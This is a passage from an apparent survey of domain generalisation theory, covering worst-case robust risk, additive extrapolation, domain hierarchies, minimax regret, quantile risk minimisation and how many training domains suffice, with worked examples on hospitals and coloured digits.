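If $M_{\text{test}}$ allows shifts only within $\mathcal{S}$, equivalent models agree on the robust risk, so a learner does not need to know $\beta^\star$ in full. Anchor regression relies on this, and its guarantee holds even when the causal coefficients are unknown. Once $M_{\text{test}}$ includes a new direction, equivalent models give different robust risks, and the data identify only a set of possible values, which is known in econometrics as partial identification.

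### A second maximum

Kostin and colleagues respond by taking a second maximum, over the set $\Theta_{\text{eq}}$ of all models $\theta$ compatible with the training data:

$$\mathfrak{R}_{\text{rob}}(\beta)=\sup_{\theta\in\Theta_{\text{eq}}}\;\sup_{P\in\mathcal{P}_\theta(M_{\text{test}})}R_P(\beta).$$

Here $\mathcal{P}_\theta(M_{\text{test}})$ is the set of test domains that model $\theta$ implies under the allowed shifts. They call this quantity the worst-case robust risk. No algorithm can go below its lowest value over all predictors with the given training domains, however many examples it has from each.

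To calculate it, they split the allowed shift into old and new directions,

$$M_{\text{test}}=\gamma M_{\text{seen}}+\gamma' RR^\top,$$

where $M_{\text{seen}}$ acts within $\mathcal{S}$ and the columns of $R$ are perpendicular unit vectors outside it. They also need an upper limit $C$ on the length of $\beta^\star$, since otherwise a compatible model could have any coefficient in a new direction and the maximum would be infinite. The part of $\beta^\star$ within $\mathcal{S}$, written $\beta^{\mathcal{S}}$, is known, so the rest has length at most $C_{\ker}=\sqrt{C^2-\|\beta^{\mathcal{S}}\|^2}$. The result is

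$$\mathfrak{R}_{\text{rob}}(\beta)=R_0(\beta)+\gamma(\beta^{\mathcal{S}}-\beta)^\top M_{\text{seen}}(\beta^{\mathcal{S}}-\beta)+\gamma'\bigl(C_{\ker}+\|R^\top\beta\|\bigr)^2.$$

The first two terms are the robust risk for shifts in known directions. The third comes from the distance between the predictor's coefficients in the new directions and the true ones. That distance is greatest when the true coefficients are as large as allowed and point in the opposite direction to the predictor's, which makes it the sum of the two lengths.

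For the hospitals, let $C^2=2$. The known coefficient on age is 1, so $C_{\ker}=1$ and the true coefficient on dose may lie anywhere between −1 and 1. Take predictors of the form $X_1+bX_2$ and let the mean square of the dose shift be at most $\gamma'$. The formula becomes

$$1+(1-b)^2+\gamma'(1+|b|)^2.$$

| $\gamma'$ | Worst case for $X_1+X_2$ | Worst case for $X_1$ alone | Best $b$ | Worst case for best $b$ |
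|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 2.25 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 4 | 17 | 6 | 0 | 6 |

The best coefficient is $(1-\gamma')/(1+\gamma')$ for $\gamma' < 1$ and zero otherwise. Kostin and colleagues prove that the same pattern holds in general. The best predictor uses some of the information in the unidentified directions when the new shifts are small, but ignores those directions once the shifts exceed a threshold.

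Even the best predictor's worst-case risk grows without limit as $\gamma'$ increases. In the hospital example it eventually rises by 1 for each unit of $\gamma'$, whereas that of $X_1+X_2$ rises by 4. In general, the lowest attainable slope is $C_{\ker}^2$ above the threshold. Anchor regression's slope is

$$\bigl(C_{\ker}+\|R^\top\beta_{\text{anchor}}\|\bigr)^2,$$

and ordinary least squares has a slope of the same form with its own coefficients. Increasing anchor regression's $\gamma$ protects against larger shifts in age but does nothing to the coefficient on dose. Anchor regression is optimal only as the new shift becomes vanishingly small, and Kostin and colleagues show that the same is true of DRIG.

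The size of this advantage depends heavily on $C$, which the user has to supply. With $C_{\ker}=10$ in the hospital example, the slopes would be 121 for $X_1+X_2$ and 100 for the best predictor. The relative gain from choosing the predictor carefully shrinks as the true coefficient becomes more uncertain.

Caution can also increase the expected error. At $\gamma'=4$, the predictor that ignores dose has a worst-case risk of 6 under either explanation. The predictor $X_1+X_2$ has a risk of 1 if the drug lengthens the stay and up to 17 if it shortens it. Someone who thought the drug had a probability below 5/16 of shortening the stay would expect a lower error from $X_1+X_2$, even at the largest allowed shift, but the worst-case criterion doesn't take such probabilities into account.

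Data from one more hospital with a different prescribing guideline would settle the question, because dose would then vary between training domains. Kostin and colleagues suggest that their method could help choose such experiments. For a given predictor, it identifies the compatible model under which that predictor would perform worst, and hence which intervention would be most useful to observe next.

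### Disturbing genes one at a time

Kostin and colleagues first tested the theory on simulated data with 15 inputs and seven training domains, which varied in six directions. They chose the true coefficients outside these directions to be as harmful as possible. When the test shifts stayed within the six directions, the errors of anchor regression and the new method levelled off as the shifts grew, but the error of least squares kept rising. When they added shifts in two new directions, all three errors rose linearly, but the new method's rose much more slowly. The new method used the correct value of $\gamma'$, so this experiment checks the calculation but gives little evidence of how the method performs in practice.

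A second experiment used gene activity in 162,751 single cells, some undisturbed and others with one gene suppressed. Kostin and colleagues kept 28 genes that are always active in undisturbed cells. They used each in turn as the label, with the three genes most strongly related to it as inputs. Each training set combined 10,691 undisturbed cells with only 20 cells in which one of the three input genes had been suppressed. Three choices of suppressed gene for each label gave 84 training problems.

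Kostin and colleagues took 0%, 33%, 67% or 100% of the test cells from those with the other two genes suppressed, and the rest from those with the same gene suppressed as in training. They also varied the strength of the shift by first using only the 10% of disturbed cells closest to the undisturbed average, then the closest 20%, and so on up to 90%.

Anchor regression and DRIG had the lowest errors when the shifts included no new directions, but did worse than ordinary least squares when any share of the directions was new. In those cases the new method had the lowest error, and its lead over anchor regression and DRIG grew with the share of new directions. Its error also stayed fairly stable as the shifts became stronger, while the errors of the earlier invariance-based methods rose sharply.

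This supports the theory's main prediction, that the ranking of methods depends on whether the test shift has a new direction. The size of the gap under other settings is less certain. Kostin and colleagues fixed $\gamma$ at 50 for anchor regression and DRIG, and these methods might have performed less poorly with smaller values. For their own method, they set $C_{\ker}=1$ and allowed equally strong shifts in every direction. This high limit probably made the method put little weight on the two genes that were not perturbed in training, which would explain its stable error. The published curves average over all 84 problems, so they do not show how often the method did worse than least squares.

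### Structure that connects new cases to old ones

A learner can do better than ignore a new direction if it knows more about how the label depends on the inputs, but not every plausible assumption helps. Suppose the label is $Y=g(x)+\text{noise}$ and $g$ never decreases. *Engression* (2023), a paper on extrapolation in regression, observes that two such functions can agree on the whole training range and differ by any amount outside it. If the noise is instead added to the input, so that $Y=g(x+\text{noise})$, it can push inputs near the edge of the range past it, and the training labels then contain some information about $g$ outside the range.

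In other problems, each input stays within its usual range but the inputs occur in new combinations. Dong and Ma (2022), in *First Steps Toward Understanding the Extrapolation of Nonlinear Models to Unseen Domains*, consider models of the form

$$f(x)=\sum_i f_i(x_i),$$

where each $f_i$ can be any function of its own feature or group of features. They prove that such models extrapolate if the distribution of each feature on its own stays about the same and the covariance matrix of the features is well conditioned, which means that no combination of features is nearly constant. The joint distribution may change much more. They describe their assumptions as stylised, but say that the result is, to their knowledge, the first to go beyond linear models without limiting how much more common any input can become.

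Additivity helps, for example, when a hospital records whether patients are old and whether they take a drug, but no old patient in the training data takes it.

| Patients | Share in training | Share in new domain | Average stay (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young, no drug | 40% | 70% | 4 |
| Old, no drug | 30% | 0% | 7 |
| Young, drug | 30% | 0% | 6 |
| Old, drug | 0% | 30% | 9, if the effects add up |

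In both domains 30% of patients are old and 30% take the drug, so each feature's own distribution is unchanged. If the effects of age and the drug are additive, the missing average for old patients who take the drug is $7+6-4=9$ days. If the drug affects old patients differently, the average could be 20 days, and we could not tell this from the three observed averages.

An error bound for this example follows from two inequalities. (This is a simple argument for two features with two values each, not Dong and Ma's proof.) Let $h$ be the difference between the learned predictor and the true averages. If both are additive, then

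$$h=c+h_1(x_1)+h_2(x_2),$$

where $h_1$ and $h_2$ have mean zero. The correlation between the features in training, $\rho$, limits how far $h_1$ and $h_2$ can cancel there:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\bigl[(h_1+h_2)^2\bigr]\ge(1-|\rho|)\,\bigl(\mathbb{E}[h_1^2]+\mathbb{E}[h_2^2]\bigr).$$

In the new domain $(h_1+h_2)^2\le 2(h_1^2+h_2^2)$, as everywhere, and the averages of $h_1^2$ and $h_2^2$ are the same as in training because each depends on one feature only. Putting these together gives

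$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[h^2]\le\frac{2}{1-|\rho|}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[h^2].$$

Here $\rho=-3/7$, so the squared error in the new domain is at most 3.5 times that in training, even though 30% of the new domain's patients belong to a group absent from the training data.

The bound breaks down as $\rho$ approaches 1 or −1. If all the old patients and no others took the drug in training, the learner could add five days to the effect of age and subtract five from that of the drug without changing any training prediction. A well-conditioned covariance matrix rules this out. For features with more than two values, the argument works only if the functions $h_1$ and $h_2$ do not cancel, and a low correlation between the features may not ensure this. If $X_1$ is standard normal and $X_2=X_1^2$, the features are uncorrelated, but $X_1^2-X_2$ is always zero. Jointly normal features avoid the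 problem, because no function of one can have a correlation above $|\rho|$ with a function of the other.

*Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (2026) studies a harder version, in which only one input at a time is nonzero in training but all of them may be nonzero at test time. An example would be testing drugs individually and then treating patients with several at once. The model lets the inputs interact through non-linear functions of their weighted sums, with the noise inside these functions. It therefore replaces additivity with another assumption about how the effects combine.

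### Distance from the convex hull

One can also bound the risk in a new domain without any model of how the label arises, using only the domain's distance from the convex hull of the training domains. The simplest such bound uses the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, moving from a distribution $p$ to a distribution $q$ cannot raise the risk by more than this distance, $\mathrm{TV}(q,p)$. Applying this to the mixture closest to $q$ gives

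$$R_q(f)\;\le\;\max_{e}R_e(f)+\min_{\lambda}\mathrm{TV}(q,p^\lambda),$$

because group DRO's objective, the first term, already covers every mixture.

For the coloured digits, the mixture of training domains closest to the test domain is the 20% domain alone. Their distance is 0.7, the difference between their flip rates. The bound on test error is therefore 20% + 70% = 90% for the colour rule, which equals its actual error, and 25% + 70% = 95% for the shape rule, whose actual error is only 25%.

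The bound is loose for the shape rule because the distance term does not depend on the predictor. It treats every change in the distribution as a possible source of error, even changes the predictor ignores. Since the term is the same for all predictors, choosing the predictor with the lowest bound is equivalent to group DRO, and the learner picks the colour rule.

The penalty can be smaller if the distance is measured only by events of the form "this predictor is wrong", for predictors in a chosen class. The penalty is then the largest change in risk for any predictor in the class. It is zero if the class contains only the shape rule, but 70 points again if the class also includes the colour rule.

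For domains that share no inputs, such as photographs and pencil sketches, the total variation distance is 1 and the bound is uninformative. Estimating the distance also requires data from the new domain, and an estimate from unlabelled data may be too low. In the coloured digits, for example, the distance between the input distributions alone is 0.35, because shape and colour agree in 65% of images in the closest training domain and 30% in the test domain. The other half of the distance comes from changes in how the label depends on the image.

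### What a learner must see before it knows the rule

Another question is how many of the possible inputs a learner must see before its data determine the answer everywhere, rather than how far a new domain may lie from the training data. Yang and colleagues study this with noise-free yes-or-no labels and infinitely many inputs, the same setting in which they proved that no learner can cope with every split between seen and unseen inputs. A domain hierarchy is a sequence of finite sets of inputs, each containing the previous one, that together cover every input. At each stage, the learner sees all the labels in the current set. It succeeds if, from some stage on, its answers are right for every input, including those it has not yet seen.

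They distinguish four guarantees by what the required number of stages may depend on. Each guarantee requires a single learner to work for every rule in the class and every hierarchy.

| The number of stages may depend on | When a guarantee is possible |
|---|---|
| The true rule and the hierarchy | The class of rules is countable |
| The hierarchy only | The class is finite |
| The true rule only | The set of inputs is finite |
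| Neither | The set of inputs is finite |

(The last two rows apply to classes of more than two rules.)

The first guarantee is weak enough that a learner can achieve it by listing the rules in a fixed order and always choosing the first one that fits the labels so far. Each wrong rule ahead of the true one eventually fails on some input, and there are only finitely many of these rules. No learner can achieve the guarantee for an uncountable class, because a learner can respond to only countably many finite sets of labelled inputs.

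The learner may have the correct rule without being able to confirm it. In one example, the inputs are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the class contains the rule that always answers "no" and, for each $i$, a rule that answers "yes" only at input $i$. If "always no" is true and comes first in the learner's list, the learner selects it at once and never switches. After a million inputs, however, the rule that answers "yes" only at input 1,000,001 still fits all the labels, as do infinitely many others.

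This class also shows why the second guarantee needs a finite class. If the hierarchy reveals the inputs in order, all the rules whose "yes" comes after input $N$ give the same labels up to that point, so no fixed $N$ is enough for every rule. In general, $N$ inputs have only $2^N$ possible labellings, so some rules in any infinite class agree on all $N$. A finite class has only finitely many pairs of rules, and for each pair, every hierarchy eventually reveals an input on which the two rules differ.

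The other two guarantees require the user to fix the number of stages before knowing the hierarchy. With infinitely many inputs, this fails for any class of three or more rules, because a hierarchy can begin with any number of inputs on which two of the rules agree. For the same reason, collecting more domains is not enough if they all leave the same question unanswered. For example, if every hospital prescribes by the same guideline, data from a thousand hospitals leave the effect of the dose as uncertain as data from two.

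Allowing a small error helps only once the hierarchy is fixed. If new inputs come from a known distribution, any rule that fits the labels so far has an error of at most the total probability of the inputs not yet seen, and that probability falls to zero as the hierarchy grows. But Yang and colleagues prove that if the distribution gives every input some probability and the class has at least three rules, no fixed number of stages guarantees a small error for every hierarchy.

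### A guarantee for a class and an order

The number of stages therefore depends on both the class of rules and the order of the domains. For example, a class might contain only two rules for whole numbers, "even" and "divisible by four". In the usual order, the two rules first disagree at the second stage, on the number 2. If a million odd numbers come first, every label is "no" for a million stages and both rules still fit.

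Yang and colleagues show that, for any countably infinite class of rules, the number of stages a learner needs can vary widely with the hierarchy. Under some hierarchy, a learner can tell the first $m$ rules in a list apart within $m$ stages, for every $m$. If the rules are instead grouped by complexity, with finitely many at each level, then for any function chosen in advance, some hierarchy makes the required number of stages grow faster than that function.

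This matters for research on length generalisation, which asks whether a model trained on short inputs works on longer ones. Yang and colleagues cite a result by Chen, Ma and Li (2025) for finite automata, simple machines that read a string one symbol at a time and have a fixed number $q$ of internal states. The correct answers for all strings of length up to $2q-2$ determine such a machine's answers for every longer string. For linear context-free grammars, a richer class, a sufficient length always exists, but no computable formula gives one in terms of the grammar's size.

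The figure $2q-2$ holds when strings are ordered by length, but it does not carry over to other orderings for the same automata, such as by difficulty or number of reasoning steps.

Changing the kind of data can remove the dependence on order. Suppose that the "yes" inputs of each rule are the points on one line, $(t, at+b)$ for $t=0,1,2,\dots$, where $a$ and $b$ are non-negative integers, and that the learner sees only "yes" inputs. There are infinitely many rules, but two different lines share at most one point, so any two points identify the line, whichever come first. Yang and colleagues prove that, if every rule has infinitely many "yes" inputs, such a guarantee exists exactly when there is a fixed limit on how many "yes" inputs two different rules can share.

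## Choosing what to minimise: worst case, excess risk or probable performance

Two people can agree on which domains may turn up and still disagree about which predictor to use. Suppose that one predictor has an error of 30% in every domain, while another has an error of 0% in half of the domains and 50% in the rest. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* uses this example to show how ERM can fail, since ERM picks the second predictor for its lower average error. Whether that is a failure depends on the criterion:

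| Criterion | First predictor (%) | Second predictor (%) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 30 | 25 | Second |
| Worst-case error | 30 | 50 | First |
| Worst-case excess error | 30 | 20 | Second |
| 90% quantile: lowest level that the error stays within in 90% of domains | 30 | 50 | First |

The excess error is the gap between a predictor and the better of the two in the same domain.

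### Worst-case risk and noisy domains

The worst-case criterion, $\min_f\max_e R_e(f)$, assumes that any domain in the set may occur, but it doesn't require the domains' probabilities. It suits safety-critical uses, where one bad failure can outweigh many small gains, because a bound on the worst-case risk holds for every domain in the set.

It typically fails when some domains are noisier than others. Every predictor has a high risk in a noisy domain, so the learner concentrates on that domain even if it can achieve little there. Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, give a small example. The learner must guess a single number and pays the squared error. In the clean domain the outcome is always 0.1. In the noisy domain it is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the mean is 0.5 and even the best guess has a risk of 0.25.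 The learner may choose only 0.3 or 0.6:

| Guess | Risk, clean domain | Risk, noisy domain | Excess risk, clean domain | Excess risk, noisy domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0 |

By worst-case risk, 0.6 wins with 0.26 against 0.29. It gains 0.03 in the noisy domain and loses 0.21 in the clean one.

We can see how the noise does this by letting the learner guess any number. If the second domain had the same mean but no noise, the guess that minimises worst-case risk would be 0.3, halfway between the two means. Noise of variance $s^2$ moves this guess to $0.3+1.25\,s^2$, until it reaches the noisy domain's mean of 0.5 at $s^2=0.16$. The variance in the example is 0.25, so the learner guesses 0.5 and the clean domain has no influence.

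### Excess risk

Agarwal and Zhang propose subtracting the lowest attainable risk in each domain before taking the maximum:

$$\min_{f\in\mathcal F}\;\max_{e\in\mathcal E_{\text{test}}}\Bigl[R_e(f)-\inf_{g\in\mathcal F}R_e(g)\Bigr].$$

They call this minimax regret optimisation, with "regret" meaning excess risk rather than the cumulative regret of a repeated game, which is a total over many rounds. The method still assumes that any test domain may occur, but it now compares the learner with someone who knew the domain in advance. In the example, the worst-case excess risk is 0.03 for the guess 0.3 and 0.21 for 0.6, so the learner picks 0.3. It would also pick 0.3 if it could guess any number, however noisy the second domain was.

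Freni and colleagues show that the same holds in regression. If the label is $f_e(X)$ plus noise, and the learner's class of predictors contains every $f_e$, the excess risk is

$$\mathbb E_e\bigl[(f_e(X)-f(X))^2\bigr],$$

and the noise variance has dropped out. Excess risk also resolves the case of the greyscale digits with 10% label noise in one domain and 25% in the other, where risk extrapolation could end up favouring a coin toss. The shape rule has no excess risk in either domain.

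Guarding against the worst training domain still covers every mixture. A single predictor for a mixture cannot beat a separate best predictor for each part, so

$$\inf_g\sum_e\lambda_eR_e(g)\;\ge\;\sum_e\lambda_e\inf_gR_e(g).$$

The excess risk on a mixture is therefore at most the weighted average of the excess risks on its parts, and so at most the largest of them. Freni and colleagues prove this and extend their result on conditional means, which required equal noise in all domains when they used squared error. With excess risk, the noise may differ as long as the inputs keep the same distribution and the class contains all weighted averages of the functions $f_e$.

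Minimising excess risk requires knowing the lowest attainable risk in each domain. Agarwal and Zhang fit a separate predictor to each candidate distribution, use its training risk as an estimate of that minimum, and subtract it from the learner's training risk. This cannot help a network large enough to fit every training example, because the estimated minimum is then zero in every domain and the estimated excess risk equals the ordinary training risk.

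The estimate is more useful for simpler classes. Agarwal and Zhang consider test distributions that reweight a single training distribution, with no weight above $B$. With $n$ examples and a bounded, smooth enough loss, the learned predictor's worst-case excess risk exceeds the lowest possible by at most order $B/\sqrt n$. For squared loss and a convex class, this gap shrinks to order $B/n$. The corresponding gap for worst-case risk cannot in general shrink faster than $1/\sqrt n$.

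Excess risk can also lead to a bad choice, as another of their examples shows (with 0.01 for a small constant that they leave open):

| Predictor | Risk, first domain | Risk, second domain | Worst-case risk | Worst-case excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.51 | 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Predictor B has the lowest worst-case excess risk, though C is almost as good in the first domain and far better in the second. This happens because A sets an extreme benchmark in the first domain, even though it is useless in the second. Agarwal and Zhang think this may happen in practice when the best predictors for different domains differ greatly, possibly because of overfitting.

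Comparing a predictor with one that always outputs zero avoids the need to estimate the best attainable risk. Freni and colleagues include this criterion, $R_e(f)-\mathbb E_e[Y^2]$, which Meinshausen and Bühlmann introduced for linear models in 2015. The noise cancels, as it does with excess risk, but the fitted predictor is pulled towards zero. Suppose labels follow $Y=X$ plus noise in one domain and $Y=3X$ plus noise in the other, with the same inputs. Minimising the worst-case excess risk gives a slope of 2, halfway between the two, while minimising the worst-case difference from the zero predictor's risk gives a slope of 1.

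A predictor with low excess risk can still be unsafe to use. In the noisy domain above, a guess of 0.5 has no excess risk but is off by 0.5 every time. Someone who must keep the error below a fixed level needs to look at the risk itself.

### Excess risk and colour

The two criteria also disagree about the coloured digits when the training flip rates are 10% and 30%:

| | Flip rate 10% | Flip rate 30% | Largest |
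|---|---|---|---|
| Colour rule, error (%) | 10 | 30 | 30 |
| Shape rule, error (%) | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Colour rule, excess (points) | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Shape rule, excess (points) | 15 | 0 | 15 |

Group DRO selects shape, while minimising the worst-case excess risk selects colour. If the flip rates range from 10% up to some limit, group DRO favours shape once the limit passes 25%, but worst-case excess error favours it only once the limit passes 40%. At a limit of 30%, I think colour is the better choice, because shape's error is 15 points higher in one domain and only five points lower in the other. A user who cannot accept an error of 30% in any domain will disagree.

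Combining excess risk with negative weights brings back the problem of impossible domains. Take the original flip rates of 10% and 20% and set $\alpha=7$, so that the set runs from −60% to the 90% test domain. At 90%, the best rule is the opposite of colour, with an error of 10%, so colour has an excess of 80 points. At −60%, which is a signed measure and not a real domain, colour has an "error" of −60%, so shape has an excess of 85 points. The learner therefore prefers colour to shape because of a domain that cannot exist. Among genuine flip rates from 0% to 90%, shape's largest excess is 25 points and colour's is 80, so the learner would choose shape.

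### Performing well with a stated probability

A worst-case criterion gives a domain that turns up once in a million draws the same influence as the most common one. Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, assume instead that training and test domains are independent draws from one distribution $\mathbb Q$ over domains. A fixed predictor's risk is then a random number, and the learner minimises one of its quantiles:

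$$\min_{f\in\mathcal F}\;\inf\bigl\{t:\Pr_{e\sim\mathbb Q}\bigl(R_e(f)\le t\bigr)\ge q\bigr\}.$$

Setting $q=0.9$ minimises the lowest level that the risk does not exceed in at least 90% of domains. Setting $q=0.5$ minimises the median risk, and $q=1$ minimises the worst-case risk, ignoring domains of probability zero. Banks call this quantity value at risk.

If 95% of future domains have flip rates below 25%, colour's error is below 25% in at least 90% of domains, so the 90% quantile favours colour. The worst case over all flip rates favours shape. To put numbers on this, suppose that the flip rate is 15% in 95% of domains and 90% in the other 5%:

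| Criterion | Colour rule (%) | Shape rule (%) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 18.75 | 25 | Colour |
| 90% quantile | 15 | 25 | Colour |
| 99% quantile | 90 | 25 | Shape |
| Average over the worst 10% of domains | 52.5 | 25 | Shape |
| Worst-case error | 90 | 25 | Shape |
| Worst-case excess error | 80 | 15 | Shape |

The 90% quantile would be 15% whether the rare domains had a flip rate of 26% or 100%. Quantiles typically fail in this way because they do not reflect how bad the results are beyond the chosen level. The superquantile, which is the average over the worst 10% of domains, does include those results. Eastwood and colleagues use it to connect their method with distributionally robust optimisation.

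### Extending the tail

In practice the learner does not know $\mathbb Q$ and has only $E$ training risks. If it took these as the whole distribution, it would be assuming that no test risk can exceed the largest training risk. Eastwood and colleagues instead replace each training risk with a bell curve centred on it and average the curves. The estimated probability that the risk is at most $t$ is

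$$\hat F(t)=\frac1E\sum_{e=1}^{E}\Phi\!\left(\frac{t-R_e(f)}{h}\right),\qquad h=\Bigl(\frac{4}{3E}\Bigr)^{1/5}s,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and $s$ is the standard deviation of the training risks. This formula for the width $h$ is one of two standard rules that they use. The curve around the largest risk has a right-hand tail, so the estimated quantile can exceed every training risk, and it grows without limit as $q$ approaches 1. They call the resulting algorithm empirical quantile risk minimisation (EQRM).

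A simpler version fits a single normal curve to the training risks. Its quantile is the mean risk plus $\Phi^{-1}(q)\,s$, which resembles V-REx with the standard deviation in place of the variance. For the original coloured digits, with flip rates of 10% and 20%, the estimates of colour's quantiles are:

| Level $q$ | No smoothing (%) | Averaged bell curves (%) | Single normal curve (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
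| 0.9 | 20 | 25.7 | 24.1 |
| 0.99 | 20 | 33.4 | 31.4 |
| 0.999 | 20 | 38.8 | 36.9 |

The shape rule's training risks are equal, so $s=0$ and its estimated quantile is 25% at every level. At $q=0.9$, the averaged curves select the shape rule and the single normal curve selects the colour rule, even though both methods use the same two training risks. With so few domains, the smoothing rule determines the form of the tail, not the data, so I would not read "90%" as a probability here. Eastwood and colleagues say that with few domains the level still controls caution, but its meaning is less precise.

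For two training domains, the single normal curve also turns out to give the same objective as MM-REx. The standard deviation of two risks is $|R_1-R_2|/\sqrt2$, and the MM-REx objective is their mean plus $(\tfrac12+\alpha)|R_1-R_2|$. The two agree when

$$\Phi^{-1}(q)=\sqrt2\,\bigl(\tfrac12+\alpha\bigr).$$

Group DRO ($\alpha=0$) thus corresponds to $q=0.76$, the switch from colour to shape at $\alpha=0.5$ to $q=0.92$, and $\alpha=1$ to $q=0.98$.

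As $q$ approaches 1, EQRM penalises any spread in the training risks so heavily that it selects the predictor with the lowest risk that is equal across domains. For linear models with squared error, Eastwood and colleagues prove that this predictor has the causal coefficients. Their theorem has weaker conditions than the corresponding one for REx and does not require separate interventions on every input. It still assumes that the causal predictor has the same risk in every domain, so label noise that varies between domains remains a problem.

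### What the 2022 experiments found

On Colored MNIST, EQRM reached a test accuracy of 71.4%, about the same as V-REx (71.6%) and close to a network trained on greyscale digits (72.1%). All the methods designed to ignore colour needed a first phase of ordinary ERM training. Without it, EQRM reached only 53.4% and V-REx 55.2%.

The iWildCam dataset is a better test of quantiles because it has many domains. The task is to identify animal species in photographs from camera traps, and each camera is a domain, with 243 for training and 48 for testing. The test risks were:

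| Method | Mean | Median | 90% quantile | 99% quantile | Worst camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1.31 | 0.76 | 2.73 | 4.99 | 5.25 |
| EQRM, $q=0.5$ | 1.11 | 0.68 | 2.15 | 4.04 | 4.11 |
| EQRM, $q=0.9$ | 0.98 | 0.63 | 1.81 | 4.11 | 4.48 |
| EQRM, $q=0.99$ | 0.99 | 0.64 | 2.00 | 3.44 | 3.55 |

Training for a high quantile did lower the high quantiles, but it also lowered the mean and median. The theory doesn't predict this, since ERM targets the mean and $q=0.5$ the median. Eastwood and colleagues suggest that 48 cameras may be an unrepresentative sample, or that the test cameras come from a different distribution than the training cameras. Training for a low quantile worked badly. With $q=0.25$, the mean risk was 2.03, and even the 25% quantile was slightly worse than ERM's.

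On a second dataset, which consists of molecules, ERM had the lowest mean risk (0.051, compared with 0.053 for EQRM with $q=0.99$), but EQRM cut the worst risk from 16.04 to 7.16. Each domain contains 3.6 molecules on average, so the worst risk may depend on very few molecules. On the DomainBed image benchmark, EQRM averaged 64.1% accuracy and ERM averaged 63.3%. The benchmark's datasets have four or six domains each, which is too few to compare quantiles.

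Eastwood and colleagues concede that real domains are rarely independent draws, since hospitals, for example, share funders and suppliers. They propose changing how people collect data, such as by picking 100 American hospitals at random, training on their data, and then deploying the system in all American hospitals. The stated probability would then be roughly accurate, at least until new hospitals open.

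### How many random domains a learner needs

Suppose a user has already fixed a rule and wants to know whether its error stays within 30% in at least 90% of domains. If the error exceeds 30% in more than 10% of domains, the chance that $E$ random domains reveal no such failure is below $0.9^E$, however the domains differ. With 29 domains this chance is less than 5%, so 29 random domains without a failure are good evidence that the rule meets this target.

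A learner that chooses its rule after seeing the domains needs more domains, because some bad rule may look good by luck. With 1,000 candidate rules, adding up the chances that each bad rule goes undetected raises the number of domains needed from 29 to 94. This sum gives no useful bound for an infinite class of rules, and *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* replaces the number of rules with a measure called the domain shattering dimension.

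The domain shattering dimension $k$ of a class of predictors is the size of the largest set of domains that the class shatters, given an acceptable error $\tau$ and a margin $\Delta$. The class shatters a set of domains if, for every way of splitting the set into two parts, some predictor in the class has an error below $\tau-\Delta$ in every domain of the first part and above $\tau$ in every domain of the second.

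The coloured digits provide a small example. Let $\tau$ be 30% and $\Delta$ four points, so that "good" means an error below 26% and "bad" means one above 30%. The class contains shape, colour and their opposites:

| Rule | Flip rate 10% | Flip rate 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 25% (good) | 25% (good) |
| Colour | 10% (good) | 90% (bad) |
| Opposite of colour | 90% (bad) | 10% (good) |
| Opposite of shape | 75% (bad) | 75% (bad) |

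All four combinations occur, so the class shatters these two domains. Shattering three domains would require eight rules, so the dimension is two. If the family contains only flip rates from 10% to 20%, every rule is either good in all the domains or bad in all of them, and the dimension falls to one. The dimension depends on both the rules and the domains.

The learner in the paper minimises the largest error over the training domains, which is group DRO's objective. Suppose that some predictor in the class has an error below $\tau-\Delta$ in every domain, with a little to spare for sampling error. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the share of new domains in which the learner's error exceeds $\tau$ is at most of order

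$$\frac{k\log^2E+\log(1/\delta)}{E}.$$

Up to logarithmic factors, the number of training domains must therefore grow in proportion to $k$ divided by the share of failures that the user will tolerate. Besides its guarantee for every mixture of the training domains, group DRO thus has a second guarantee that covers most domains from the same source, including those outside the convex hull. The paper also proves that no algorithm can do much better in general, though the lower bound uses a slightly stricter error threshold and may add a few domains to the family.

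The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension $d$ of a class of predictors is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible combination. It is the standard measure of how many examples a learner needs within one domain. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* proves that $k$ is at most of order $d\log(1/\Delta)$. So any class that is learnable from examples in the ordinary sense is also learnable from random domains, as long as it contains a predictor that is good in all of them.

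Threshold rules of the form "yes if $x\ge i$" show that the logarithm is necessary. Their VC dimension is one, because no threshold labels 3 "yes" and 5 "no". But a domain's correct labels can alternate along the line so that odd-numbered thresholds have an error slightly below 30% and even-numbered ones slightly above. Other labellings produce any other pattern of good and bad thresholds. With $2^k$ thresholds, $k$ such domains can therefore realise every combination of good and bad across the domains. The gap between good and bad shrinks roughly as $2^{-k}$, so a margin of $\Delta$ allows about $\log(1/\Delta)$ domains.

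Like the quantile, the theorem limits how often the predictor fails but not how badly. The domain shattering dimension is also hard to compute, and the theorem assumes that some predictor is good everywhere, which can be false.

In the family where 5% of domains have a flip rate of 90%, the shape rule performs well in every domain, so the assumption holds. A learner choosing between shape and colour by worst training error picks shape if its training set includes at least one of these rare domains. The chance of this is 95% with 59 random training domains, 49% with 13, and just under 10% with two, the number in Colored MNIST.

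## What a one-round game cannot show about difficulty

Extrapolation is widely believed to be harder than interpolation. A common version of this belief is that ERM can interpolate but not extrapolate. Rosenfeld and colleagues call this folklore because nobody had worked out in what sense extrapolation is harder. They argue that the one-round game is poorly suited to answering that question.

### The argument against a single round

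Whether or not negative weights are allowed, the adversary only has to compare the $E$ corners of the set. Interpolation and extrapolation both amount to minimising the largest of $E$ numbers, so the form of the game gives no reason to think extrapolation is harder.

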